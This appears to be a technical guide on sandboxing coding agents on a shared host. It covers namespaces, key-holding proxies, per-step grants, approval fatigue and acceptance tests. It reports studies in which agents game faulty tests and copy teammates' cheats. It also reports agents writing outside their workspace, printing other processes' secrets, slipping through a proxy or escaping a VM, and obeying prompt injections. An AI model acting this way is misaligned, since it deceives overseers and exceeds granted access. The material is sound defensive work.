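- block the administrative functions that package installers never use
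- let the service connect only to the registries it needs
- watch for unusual traffic
- secure the service as if it were directly exposed to the internet

A mirror with fixed contents makes the second precaution easy, because the part that serves packages needs no outbound connections. These precautions matter for many products. *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment* (Willison, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's sandbox blocked general internet access for the code it ran but allowed package installs through internal proxies.

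The developer should then look for other places where one agent can create names the other can see, such as log directories, issue titles and branches on a shared Git server. The developer can remove most of these and use Lampson's masking for the rest. For example, the launcher could upload A's commits to a branch called `agent-a/task-17` instead of letting A choose the name. A can still put a message in the code or the commit text, so the developer should review both before B downloads them.

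#### A separate network for each agent

A *network namespace* has its own network devices, addresses, routes and firewall rules. A new one contains only a loopback device, which programs use to connect to others in the same namespace, and even that is switched off at first. The launcher can connect A's namespace to the host with a pair of virtual network devices that work like the two ends of a cable:

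```
ip netns add agent-a
ip link add veth-a type veth peer name eth0 netns agent-a
ip addr add 10.0.1.1/30 dev veth-a
ip link set veth-a up
ip -n agent-a addr add 10.0.1.2/30 dev eth0
ip -n agent-a link set lo up
ip -n agent-a link set eth0 up
```

The launcher starts the harness inside this namespace. A can contact the host at `10.0.1.1`, but it has no route to the internet or to B's namespace, and `agent-a` can't add one because it is an ordinary account. The separate namespaces also stop A and B from reaching each other through local sockets that have no file path.

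A could still connect to any program on the host that accepts connections at this address, such as a database. Firewall rules on the host can limit A to the proxy's port:

```
nft add table inet agents
nft add chain inet agents input '{ type filter hook input priority 0; }'
nft add rule inet agents input iifname "veth-a" ct state established accept
nft add rule inet agents input iifname "veth-a" tcp dport 3128 accept
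nft add rule inet agents input iifname "veth-a" drop
```

The first of the three rules lets A answer connections the developer opens, for example to view a website A is building. The other two allow new connections from A to the proxy and block everything else.

#### A proxy that holds the keys

An *egress proxy* makes outbound connections on an agent's behalf and refuses those that break its rules. Usually, the agent asks the proxy to connect to a named host and then sends encrypted data through that connection. The proxy can check the host's name but not what the agent does there.

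A needs only three services, so the developer can use a stricter design. The proxy offers A one address for each service, such as `http://10.0.1.1:3128/model`, and handles a prompt like this:

1. A's harness sends the prompt to this address without a key.
2. The proxy recognises A by its network device and checks that A may make this kind of request.
3. It removes any key in the request and adds A's real one.
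4. It sends the request to the model provider over an encrypted connection and returns the reply.

This keeps the real key out of A's sandbox. Removing other keys also matters because an injected instruction might supply the attacker's own key and tell A to upload files to the attacker's account with the same provider. The proxy can also block deletions and uploads at the other services, since it can read each complete request. It looks up host names itself, so A doesn't need access to a name resolver and can't use the route that OpenAI's agent found in September.

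The proxy now has access that A lacks, so it is a target in the same way as Artifactory. It should run under its own account, connect only to the three services, and store no replies that one agent could use to learn about the other's requests.

#### What the repairs cost

| Repair | Cost | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Token for each agent | More tokens to create and replace, and some services don't offer narrow permissions | Misuse of the permissions an agent has |
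| Fixed package mirror | Disk space, and a delay whenever an agent needs a new package | A malicious package that the developer added |
| No shared writable names | Agents can't coordinate directly, so the developer has to pass work between them | Messages inside work that the developer passes on |
| Network namespaces | Setup as root, and tests can no longer use a database on the host | Attacks on the proxy |
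| Filtering proxy | Another program to maintain, and both agents stop if it fails | Private data in permitted requests, such as prompts |

Agents could still communicate slowly through locks on shared files. Giving each agent its own copy of `/usr` and the packages would prevent this but take more disk space. Separate copies are hardly worthwhile for two agents that work for the same person, though a microVM with its own disk image provides them anyway.

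### Why agents should see less of each other's work

Agents can also pick up bad habits from each other's work, even when none of them is trying to communicate. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. It was told not to special-case the tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

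When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, which marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record and 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated. Adding a line saying an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked well before the record marked a cheat as accepted, but much less well afterwards.

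Vaid offers two explanations for why agents copy cheats. They may treat an accepted cheat as permission, or the record may show them a method that works. Agents copied the same code at different rates when only its label changed, which supports the first explanation. They also copied rejected cheats, which supports the second. Under either explanation, an agent that can't see the cheat has less reason to copy it.

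The experiments probably overstate how often this would happen on the example host. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every problem was built to tempt agents into cheating. Most of the experiments also used a single OpenAI model, and the effect depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times. But a coding project can easily contain a faulty test, and B could come across A's workaround in a shared branch.

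The developer should therefore let B see A's code only after it has passed a review and tests that A couldn't see. The developer should keep rejected code where neither agent can read it, although Vaid didn't test whether removing it from the record stops the spread. Starting a fresh session for each task should also help. When agents moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated on it if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, and 32% if they hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. With these restrictions, B will sometimes have to solve a problem that A has already solved honestly.

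## Granting authority for one step and taking it back

Agent A's mounts, network rules and tokens stay the same for the whole task, but its needs change as it works, so the sandbox allows too much for most of the task and too little for part of it. A can contact the package index for hours, though it needs the index only for the minute it takes to install a package. If the cause of a failing login test turns out to be in B's library, A can't read that library's code.

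Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes fixed sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure them for each new thing the agent should do. The developer of an ordinary program can find out beforehand which files it opens. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that the tools and files an agent will need for a task aren't known in advance. The paper recommends issuing authority when a specific action needs it. A's login would then only identify A, and permission to do anything would come separately.

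### How PORTICO opens and closes access

Santos-Grueiro uses the term *lingering authority* for access that an agent keeps after the step that justified it. The same paper describes PORTICO, a reference monitor that sits between the model and its tools and grants access for one step at a time.

In the paper's main example, an agent has to add an optional timeout to `src/api.py` and carry it through to `src/serialization.py`. Before the run, someone writes a *task contract*. It lists what the agent can use from the start, what it may request later, which events end a grant and what is always forbidden. PORTICO then distinguishes four sets of operations, each contained in the one before it:

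- *Available*: the agent has a tool for the operation. A file-reading tool makes reading any file available, even the SSH key.
- *Reachable*: the sandbox lets the tool get to the resource. The project's packaging notes are reachable, but the SSH key isn't.
- *Admissible*: the contract allows the operation, either now or after a grant. Editing `src/serialization.py` is admissible, but reading the packaging notes isn't.
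- *Executable now*: the agent has live permission. At the start, this covers only the API file, its test file and the command that runs those tests.

The run goes like this:

1. The model tries to read `notes/packaging.md`. PORTICO refuses, because nothing in the contract allows it.
2. The model requests access to `src/serialization.py`. The request matches a rule in the contract, so PORTICO creates *handles*, short identifiers such as `g0001:r1`, and offers them to the model on its next turn. Nobody has opened the file yet.
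3. The model reads and edits the file through the handles.
4. PORTICO runs the relevant tests. They pass, which closes the grant, and the handles disappear from the model's options.
5. The model tries an old handle again. PORTICO refuses before anything happens to the file.

The file's name is still in the conversation after step 4, but the agent can't open the file with the name alone. The model also can't close or extend a grant by writing that it has finished a subtask. Only events from outside the model can do that, such as a test run that PORTICO started or a person's approval. To get the same file again, the agent needs both a new request and a new event of this kind.

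### Testing the revocation

Santos-Grueiro isolated the effect of revocation by comparing PORTICO with a version that granted the same authority at the same times but never revoked it.

| Attempt after the grant should have ended | PORTICO | Same grants, no revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the file again | 0 of 10 allowed | 10 of 10 allowed |
| Writing through the old handle, in a scripted run | 0 of 6 carried out | 6 of 6 carried out |
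| A live model following a planted instruction to reuse the handle | 0 of 6 carried out | 6 of 6 carried out |

In the first test, both versions completed all ten tasks, so revocation didn't lower the completion rate. The results are clear-cut because they mostly check that the mechanism works as designed, and they don't show how often an agent would misuse an old grant on its own.

Broader tests measured how the restrictions affected task success. In 185 runs of ordinary coding tasks, the agent succeeded 21% of the time when it could use only its initial permissions, 87% with PORTICO's grants and 97% with a fixed list of allowed tools and paths. PORTICO kept every run within its contract, but the same contract supplied both the rules and the scoring, so the perfect score is little evidence that the contract was a good one.

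In supplementary tests on real Python projects, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task and model, while the version without revocation succeeded in all 42. Some grants closed too early, and some models didn't request access again. Agent A could have the same problem if the login tests passed and a reviewer then wanted one more change to the same file.

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether it helps to hide options the agent can't currently use. Over 20 runs, PORTICO blocked 67 forbidden attempts when the model saw a narrow set of options and 84 when it saw a broader set. None succeeded in either case. A second check on different tasks gave the opposite result, with 48 blocked attempts for the narrow set and 39 for the broad one. Hiding options may prevent some wasted attempts, but the protection comes from checking the handle when the agent uses it.

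### What PORTICO relies on

PORTICO works only if every tool call goes through it, which is hard to ensure when an agent runs code. Once A may run `pytest`, a test can open any file reachable in the sandbox without using a handle. The kernel must therefore help enforce the grants. The launcher could start each command in a fresh sandbox that contains only the files A may use at that moment. It couldn't relax a running sandbox instead, because a process can tighten its Landlock rules but never loosen them.

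The monitor also needs a correct catalogue of what each tool call does. Listing these effects is easy for a tool that reads one file but hard for a line of shell script, so PORTICO refuses commands it can't classify unless someone approves them. If A can make several calls at once, the monitor has to check the handle immediately before each call takes effect. Otherwise, a write approved just before the handle closes could happen just after it closes.

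Finally, someone has to write a good contract. One that is too narrow blocks legitimate work, and PORTICO will still enforce one that is too broad. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts take to write. A developer probably won't write one from scratch for a ten-minute bug fix, so templates for common kinds of task seem necessary. The paper's eight templates covered all of its 70 test tasks.

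### Time limits and budgets

It is natural to end a grant when the test passes, but the test may never pass, and an agent could even keep its access by leaving it broken. A grant with a time limit, called a *lease*, ends regardless. The limit is hard to choose because the same edit might take 20 seconds or, if it has to wait for a build, half an hour. Ending the grant when the tests pass or the time runs out, whichever comes first, avoids the worst cases.

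*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) adds a budget for elevated access, so that an agent holding many extra permissions loses them sooner. In a simulated prompt injection, the budget ran out and eight extra read permissions ended 42 to 49 minutes before their leases would have expired. But a fixed ceiling on what the agent could ever do, not the budget, stopped the attempted theft both before and after those permissions ended. The simulation is only an illustration, but a time limit wouldn't be enough for agent A either. Sending away the SSH key takes less than a second, so no lease is short enough to make that access safe.

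### Why a secret string is a poor capability

Most services outside the host grant access through a secret string, such as `DEPLOY_TOKEN`, which a language model can copy like any other text. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a key that enters a model's context can end up in the conversation history, logs, long-term memory, generated code and error messages. Deleting the original message doesn't remove these copies, so the owner has to cancel the key.

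Keys often get into the context by accident. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 published agent add-ons and found credential leaks in 520. Leftover debugging output accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities. Printing a key to the terminal is careless in any program, but an agent's harness also passes the printed text to the model.

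A model may then give the key to the wrong recipient. In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) gave seven models invented account details and sent the models to fake login pages. Every model submitted private details to some of these pages, both when the user had asked it to log in there and when the user had only asked it to sort an inbox. Giving the models the genuine addresses and explaining how to check them helped most models, but the model still decided whether to submit the details.

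PORTICO's handle `g0001:r1` is text too, and A could paste it into a public commit, but nobody could use it there because PORTICO looks the handle up in its own table and accepts it only within the same task, for the same file and operation, until the grant closes. File descriptors have the same advantage.

For web services, the developer's proxy already keeps A's keys outside the sandbox. Kenney and colleagues describe a similar design that adds a key only to requests for the service's own address, so a fake login page would receive no key even if it fooled the model. They tested their company's product with 16 probes, which included searching the sandbox for keys and sending requests to sites that repeat back whatever they receive. None of the probes revealed the key. The test was small and not independent, but the design is sound.

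Keeping the key away from the model doesn't reduce what the key permits, so the proxy still has to check each action.

### Passing authority to a sub-agent

Agents increasingly hand parts of a job to other agents. Suppose agent A has a token for the issue tracker that allows reading and commenting, and it starts a *sub-agent* to summarise bug reports about logins. The sub-agent only needs to read, and the reports it reads are written by strangers, which is a good reason not to let it comment.

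#### Macaroons

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, introduced a kind of token that its holder can weaken without contacting the service that issued it. Macaroons use HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a key and a message. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the key. A macaroon for the sub-agent could look like this, where `K` is a secret that only the issue tracker knows:

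```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "token 17")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "project = login")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation = read")
```

1. The tracker computes `s0` and `s1` and gives A the first two messages along with `s1`.
2. A adds the condition "operation = read" and computes `s2`, using `s1` as the key.
3. A gives the sub-agent all three messages and `s2`, but keeps `s1`.
4. When the sub-agent sends a request, the tracker recomputes the chain from `K`. It accepts the request only if the result is `s2` and the request meets every condition.

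The sub-agent can add conditions, but it can't remove "operation = read" without `s1`. A condition, or *caveat*, can also set an expiry time or require proof from another service, for example that a reviewer has approved the request. Since macaroons take little computation to create, they can expire within seconds, which makes revocation easier.

Anyone who copies a macaroon can still use it unless a caveat ties it to a particular user or machine, so it should stay in the harness or proxy, like any other key. Only the service that holds `K` can check it.

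Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026) pass authority between agents in *CAPMAS* using macaroons, tokens that a holder can restrict without contacting the issuer. Restricting a token this way was about 30 times faster than requesting a narrower one from a central server. They also note that attenuation doesn't determine how much authority a sub-agent should get. If A passes on its whole token, the sub-agent has no more authority than A, as attenuation requires, but it can still comment. *CAPMAS* chooses permissions by comparing the user's request with descriptions of what each permission does, and it found the full set for about 90% of test requests. For the rest, the agent would need some way to ask for more permissions.

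#### AgentCap

In *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), a policy engine checks each tool call the model proposes. If the call passes, the engine signs a short-lived token for one action on one resource, and a separate gateway verifies the token before the tool runs. In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one transfer. The agent must also have permission to check the balance first.

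AgentCap also checks where important arguments came from. If the recipient of a payment appears only in a document the agent has read, and not in the user's request or another trusted source, the engine refuses the payment. This kind of check could catch the forged signing key in A's repository, because its value came from a tampered test. But the policy would have to specifically protect the contents of `src/auth/keys.py`, and much of what a coding agent writes legitimately depends on test output.

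An agent can pass a sub-agent a token for the same action and resource as its own, but that token can't allow more calls or expire later. Each handover also reduces how many more times the token can be passed on. AgentCap can't narrow the resource, so A couldn't use its access to the whole repository to give a sub-agent access to only one directory.

A trust score is another way to revoke authority. It starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each refused or suspicious call, so an agent loses write access after two such calls and all access after three. Transfers require a score of 0.8, so by the paper's formula, one refused call, even an honest mistake, would block them until the agent had made about 79 normal calls to restore its score.

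The results on two sets of simulated prompt injections are good:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Fall in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Some of the remaining attacks succeeded if the agent merely gave a particular answer, which no check on tool calls can prevent. Others used arguments or data fields that the policy left unprotected. The researchers wrote the policies themselves, from the benchmarks' tools and tasks, and ran each test once. A developer writing a policy for unpredictable work would probably leave more gaps.

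#### DelegateGuard

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo et al., 2026) describes a monitor whose grants can be narrowed in more ways. Each grant names its holder, the purpose, the kinds of data involved, the permitted operations, the permitted destinations and how many more times the holder may delegate. A sub-agent's grant can't exceed its parent's in any of these. Revoking a grant also revokes every grant derived from it, so if the developer cancels A's task, a sub-agent that wakes up later can't continue.

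In a test with a small open model, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked workflows without the DelegateGuard monitor and in 9 with it. In a related test, a fixed list of allowed destinations prevented leaks about as well. But DelegateGuard blocked all ten attempts to act after cancellation or to send the wrong data to an allowed destination, while the list permitted all ten.

The nine leaks all came from code review, where the agent's legitimate output was a comment that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this gap is unavoidable for any monitor that ignores the content of a message. Such a monitor can't tell a harmless comment from one containing a secret, so it must either allow both or block both. A filter that looked for the secret stopped every leak in the workflow tests, but also blocked 80% of the legitimate work. A's posts to the issue tracker pose the same problem,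 so the developer needs a review of their text, whatever tokens A holds.

One careless permission can undo most of the protection. When the researchers added a single outside address to the allowed destinations "for convenience", 30 of the 45 attacks in the main test succeeded.

### Asking a person

The developer can also grant authority by answering an approval prompt. The developer often knows things that aren't in any contract, such as whether B's library is about to change anyway. The approval comes from outside the model, so injected text can't forge it if the harness keeps the approval prompt separate from the conversation.

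But people stop reading prompts when there are too many. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate is weak evidence that people aren't reading them. In a more direct test, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their normal prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less than real owners would, but this doesn't explain why they refused less often after more prompts.

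Code review shows a similar trend. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The agents may have improved, so the study can't establish that the reviewers became careless.

Tired users also turn single approvals into permanent ones. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a standing rule for shell commands. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which in practice means any command. A standing rule grants lingering authority because no event ends it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), and they warn that repeated approval may reflect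 fatigue and shouldn't count as a lasting preference.

Approval prompts are also hard to judge. Zhong and colleagues found that 31 of their 290 reports of file damage involved prompts that showed a command without its effects. A user who approves `python3 setup.py`, for example, approves whatever that script contains. In 80 reports, a few of which are also among the 31, users had let the agent act without prompts.

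Anthropic instead has a second model judge each action. In the same experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and didn't get worse over a session. It is a better reviewer than a tired person, but it still missed about one command in nine, so it can't replace the sandbox. Having users write rules in advance isn't clearly better than having them approve each action. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised simulated agents, and the rules participants wrote stopped less overreach than approving each action did.

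People do seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. The developer of the example host should therefore let A work without prompts inside its sandbox and save them for requests that cross its boundary. One might look like this:

```
Agent A asks to READ  /srv/b/repo/lib/session.py
It will not be able to change the file.
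Access ends when tests/auth passes, or after 20 minutes.
Agent's explanation: "A login test fails inside this file."
```

[Allow]  [Refuse this file]  [Refuse all of B's repository]
```

The prompt shows what approval would do and when the access ends, and it has no "always allow" button. It offers two refusals because Salerno and colleagues suggest distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. If the developer could reject only the one action, A might respond by asking for the next file in the same directory. The explanation is in quotation marks because A wrote it, possibly influenced by an injection, so the developer should base the decision on the other lines.

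## Testing whether the isolation holds for a learned agent

Agent A now has its own account, mount table, network and tokens, and a way to request more access. Any of these could contain a mistake, such as a forgotten socket or a file tool that runs outside the sandbox, so the developer should test them before relying on them. A learned agent needs more testing than an ordinary program because some of the results depend on which actions the model takes.

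### What stays the same and what changes

The kernel treats a system call the same way whoever makes it. If A's mount table has no path to the SSH key, opening the key fails whether the model made a mistake, followed an injected instruction or ran a stranger's test file. The memory limit and the lack of a network route also constrain A in all three cases.

A's behavior is harder to predict because its actions depend on the text it reads, so a record of one session is a poor guide to the next. Untrusted text can lead A to misuse authority it legitimately has, either through the context that all its tool results share or through notes saved in an earlier session. A also tends to try another route after a refusal, so a gap that an ordinary program would never hit can matter a great deal.

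### Scripted runs and real-model runs

A test must therefore show both what the software blocks and what the model does. Li and colleagues used a separate kind of run for each. In a *scripted run*, a script replaces the model and issues the harness's own tool calls, which shows whether anything blocks an action, whatever a model would choose. In a *real-model run*, the model receives a task and chooses its own actions.

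The researchers tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, each in a default mode, an "edits" mode and a "bypass" mode with the fewest checks. Every run started in a fresh container with no internet route, and a relay outside the container held the key for the model. They judged the results from the container's files and processes, and counted an action as blocked only after confirming that the agent had attempted it.

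All three harnesses used the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol, so differences between them probably come from their prompts and tools. But the results don't show how a Claude model behaves in Claude Code or a Gemini model in Gemini CLI.

### What the three coding agents blocked

| Action | Scripted runs | Real-model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Write a file outside the workspace | In bypass mode, only Gemini CLI's file tool refuses. The shell can write there under all three. | Gemini CLI's agent wrote the file through the shell in 5 of 5 |
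| Contact an internal server | The web tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI check the address. The shell can connect under all three. | Codex CLI's agent connected in 5 of 5, Gemini CLI's in 1 of 5, Claude Code's in none |
| Read a secret from another process's environment | Possible under all three | Codex CLI's agent printed it in 5 of 5 and Claude Code's in 4 of 5. Gemini CLI's masked it every time. |

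The middle row shows why a developer needs both kinds of run. In the real-model runs, Claude Code's agent never tried to contact the internal server, so those runs don't show whether Claude Code would have blocked the connection. The scripted runs show that the agent's shell would have connected.

In the default and edits modes, Codex CLI's kernel sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompt stopped the write, so the first row doesn't mean that these products' sandboxes fail. The problem is that the check covers only one tool, and users may believe that it protects the whole agent.

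Sub-agents had their parent's write access, including any access outside the workspace, in all 45 scripted runs across all nine combinations of harness and mode. Having a sub-agent read untrusted text therefore doesn't reduce the risk unless the developer also gives it less access.

#### Saved text and stopped tasks

In all three products, text that an agent writes to a memory file appears in the model's input at the start of the next session. A note in the user's own memory file appears in every project. Deleting the file doesn't fully remove the note, because the session transcript keeps a copy. A forged transcript record can also reach the model. When Li and colleagues added one in the right format and resumed the session, the harness presented it to the model as a message from the user in all 24 runs.

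On the example host, A's home directory is temporary, so notes and transcripts stored there disappear with A's view. Notes in the repository survive, so the developer should review them like code. The developer should also start a new session instead of resuming one that may have read malicious text.

Stopping an agent's task can also fail. Claude Code's stop tool reported success while the process kept running. The launcher should instead kill every process in A's control group by writing `1` to the group's `cgroup.kill` file, then check that the group is empty.

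In the experiments, a forged date in a note changed none of 30 runs, because the agents could check the real date with a command. But in all 15 runs where a tool gave a forged time, the agents accepted it. The launcher should therefore decide when a time-limited grant expires, using the host's clock.

### Why five out of five is limited evidence

Li and colleagues repeated each real-model test five times and avoided saying that a result always holds. With so few runs, the true rate could be much lower than 100%. They used the *Wilson interval*, which estimates the range of true rates that fit an observed rate. Let p be the true rate, p̂ the observed rate and n the number of runs. At 95% confidence, z is 1.96 and the interval contains every p for which

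(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² × p(1 − p) / n

For five out of five, p̂ is 1 and n is 5. The lower end of the range is where the two sides are equal:

(1 − p)² = z² × p(1 − p) / 5

1 − p = z² × p / 5

p = 5 / (5 + z²) = 5 / 8.84 = 0.57

An agent that takes the action in only 57% of runs would still take it five times in a row about 6% of the time, so five runs can't rule out a rate that low with much confidence.

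The same formula shows how little a few clean runs prove. If A behaves well in all n runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as z² / (n + z²):

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 43% |
| 20 | 16% |
| 75 | 5% |
| 381 | 1% |

These bounds apply only to the tested situation and assume the runs are independent. An attacker can try many wordings and use whichever works best, so a 5% bound for one injection is weak evidence about another. Scripted runs don't need this calculation, because the same calls should give the same result if the software and its settings don't change.

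### The map of 116 mechanisms

The experiments were part of a broader comparison in which Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from standard operating-systems textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in coding agents and similar products. Eleven have a counterpart that works in essentially the same way. Another 26 have one whose protection depends on the model's cooperation or on a check that another route bypasses, and 14 have one that works differently enough that the usual reasoning no longer applies. The remaining 65, including resource limits and an audit log that the audited program can't change, have no counterpart.

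This is a useful list of what to look for, but the count of 65 is a poor measure of how insecure agents are. The count gives a missing debugger the same weight as missing privilege levels. It also covers only protections inside the agent, so moving A from the account `dev` into the sandbox built for it wouldn't change the count.

"Missing" means that the researchers found no counterpart in the documentation and literature they searched. They tested only 25 mechanisms, and 84 verdicts rest on their own analysis. The tests changed two verdicts from "missing" to something milder. If the 84 untested verdicts changed at the same rate, about seven more mechanisms would no longer be rated "missing" and 58 still would be, which is half of the total. That estimate is shaky because the researchers didn't pick the tested mechanisms at random.

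### Four agents without separation between tool results

Pirch and colleagues examined a different kind of agent, general-purpose assistants that connect to a user's files, email and other accounts. They chose the most popular project on GitHub from each of four groups: OpenClaw for broad functionality, IronClaw for security, Nanobot for small size and NemoClaw for running an existing agent inside a secure environment. They checked each for nine kinds of protection found in operating systems.

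None of the four separates the results of different tools. If one tool fetches a malicious web page, the page's text is still in the model's context when the model writes the next shell command. All four also check file access at the same privilege level at which they process input, so an attack on the input handling could also reach the file checks.

The sandboxes differ more in what they cover. IronClaw runs many of its tools in a restricted environment with access to the workspace and to permitted addresses, but not the tools it calls through an MCP server. NemoClaw puts the whole agent in a sandbox and filters all its network traffic, which leaves fewer routes uncovered. Even in NemoClaw, an add-on can replace a trusted tool with another program, for example by changing where the shell looks for commands.

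Pirch and colleagues conclude that using these agents securely takes detailed knowledge and careful configuration. They left out coding agents, which they consider more tightly controlled, so their results for files and networks don't transfer directly to agent A. Their results for the shared context do, because A's harness handles context the same way. Giving each tool call a fresh context with only the data it needs, as they suggest, would make attacks harder, but some untrusted text would still get through because a coding agent often has to read a test's output to fix the code.

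### An acceptance test for the example host

The developer can turn these findings into a test that A's sandbox has to pass before A starts work. The test should run on a copy of the host inside a virtual machine, with dummy keys in place of real ones. Help Net Security reports that SandboxEscapeBench, the source of the container tests mentioned earlier, also puts its containers inside virtual machines, so that an agent that escapes its container is still confined to the virtual machine.

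The scripted part tries each forbidden action through every route A has: the file tool, the shell, a symbolic link, a path containing `..`, a test that A runs and a sub-agent.

| Action | Expected result | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Read the SSH key | "No such file or directory" | The dummy key appears nowhere in A's output or files |
| Write to B's repository or create a name in the package cache | Refused | Both directories are unchanged |
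| Change `AGENTS.md`, a Git hook or the harness settings | Refused | The files are unchanged on the host |
| Contact an unlisted server, by name and by address | Refused | The server's log shows no connection |
| Look up an outside name | Refused | The resolver's log shows no request |
| Stop B or read its environment | Refused | B keeps running and its dummy secret doesn't appear in A's output |
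| Use Docker or the SSH key agent | No socket found | Docker starts nothing and the key agent signs nothing |
| Search for service keys | None found | A's environment, files and process memory |
| Start 600 processes | Fails at the limit of 512 | B's tests take their usual time |
| Use a file grant after it has ended | Refused | The file is unchanged |
| Keep a process running after the launcher stops A | Impossible | A's control group is empty |
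| Run the login tests and install a package | Succeeds | The test report and A's virtual environment |

The last row is needed because a sandbox that blocks everything would pass the rest of the test. NVIDIA also recommends keeping old code and secrets from accumulating in a sandbox, so the developer should start a second session and search it for dummy secrets left over from the first.

A test like this can easily pass for the wrong reason. Li and colleagues list mistakes that misled them at first. All three products ignored the researchers' first forged transcript record, but only because it had the wrong format. In another experiment, two agents tried to fetch a page with a tool that rejected the address. The page was never fetched, so a later search found no leftover content and the test appeared to pass. One tool printed "deleted" for a command that the harness had rejected.

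The developer should therefore run every forbidden action once without the sandbox, as `dev`, and confirm that it works. If a script misspells the path to the SSH key, for instance, this control run will fail too and reveal the error. The control run should also use the copy of the host, since some of these actions are destructive.

The tests with a real model should include an ordinary bug fix, a bug whose quickest fix is in B's repository, and the tampered test with the forged signing key. Running each test 75 times would be enough to detect fairly common failures. The developer should record refused attempts as well as successful ones, because frequent attempts to reach B's repository suggest that the instructions are unclear or that A needs a way to ask for help.

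The forged key needs a different standard because the sandbox lets A write to `src/auth/keys.py`, so some runs may succeed without any fault in the sandbox. The developer needs to know how often A makes the change and whether the final review catches it.

Any failure in the scripted part should stop the launch until the developer fixes it. A clean result in the real-model part is weaker evidence, and it becomes outdated. In SandboxEscapeBench's published results from March 2026, no model escaped through the kernel. By late August, a Trail of Bits researcher quoted by Schneier reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber could break out of a virtual machine, and that how often it succeeded "removed all doubt".

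The developer should repeat the test whenever the model, harness, kernel or list of tools changes. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, thinks one assessment at the start is not enough for a long task, and would reassess the agent each time it gains a new ability or tool (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). Running the scripted part of the test before every new grant would be slow, but checking the files and connections that the grant adds would take only seconds.

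### Scoring a sandbox from 0 to 4

The acceptance test gives many separate results, so two sandboxes are hard to compare. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published in March 2026, scores the strength of each protection on a scale that TechRadar describes as follows. The examples apply the scale to agent A.

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces the limit | A runs as `dev` and can read the SSH key |
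| 1 | The limit works only if the process cooperates | An environment variable tells programs to use a proxy, but they can ignore it |
| 2 | Software enforces the limit and the process can't bypass it from inside, but an operator can change it | The filtering proxy |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the limit, which is irreversible once applied | A's Landlock rules |
| 4 | The protected resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox | Service keys that only the proxy holds |

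The taxonomy applies the scale to seven layers: separation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. It then uses the scores to judge specific threats. For example, a sandbox addresses data theft if its file, network and credential layers all score at least 2.

A's sandbox meets that standard, but A could still paste private code into a permitted post on the issue tracker. The scale also assumes that each protection works as designed. The TechRadar article rates the network boundary in OpenAI's July incident a 2, but agents got through it by exploiting a flaw in the proxy.

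A single score for files is also misleading for A. The SSH key deserves a 4 because it doesn't exist in A's view, but the signing key in A's own repository deserves a 0 because nothing stops A from changing it. The taxonomy has a separate scale for how finely a product can set its limits, but a fine-grained rule doesn't help if the task requires access to the file.

For sandboxes that combine several products, the taxonomy takes the highest score at each layer. This is reasonable only if the products cover the same routes. Claude Code's sandbox enforces its file rules on shell commands but not on the file tools, so its score for the shell shouldn't count for the whole agent.

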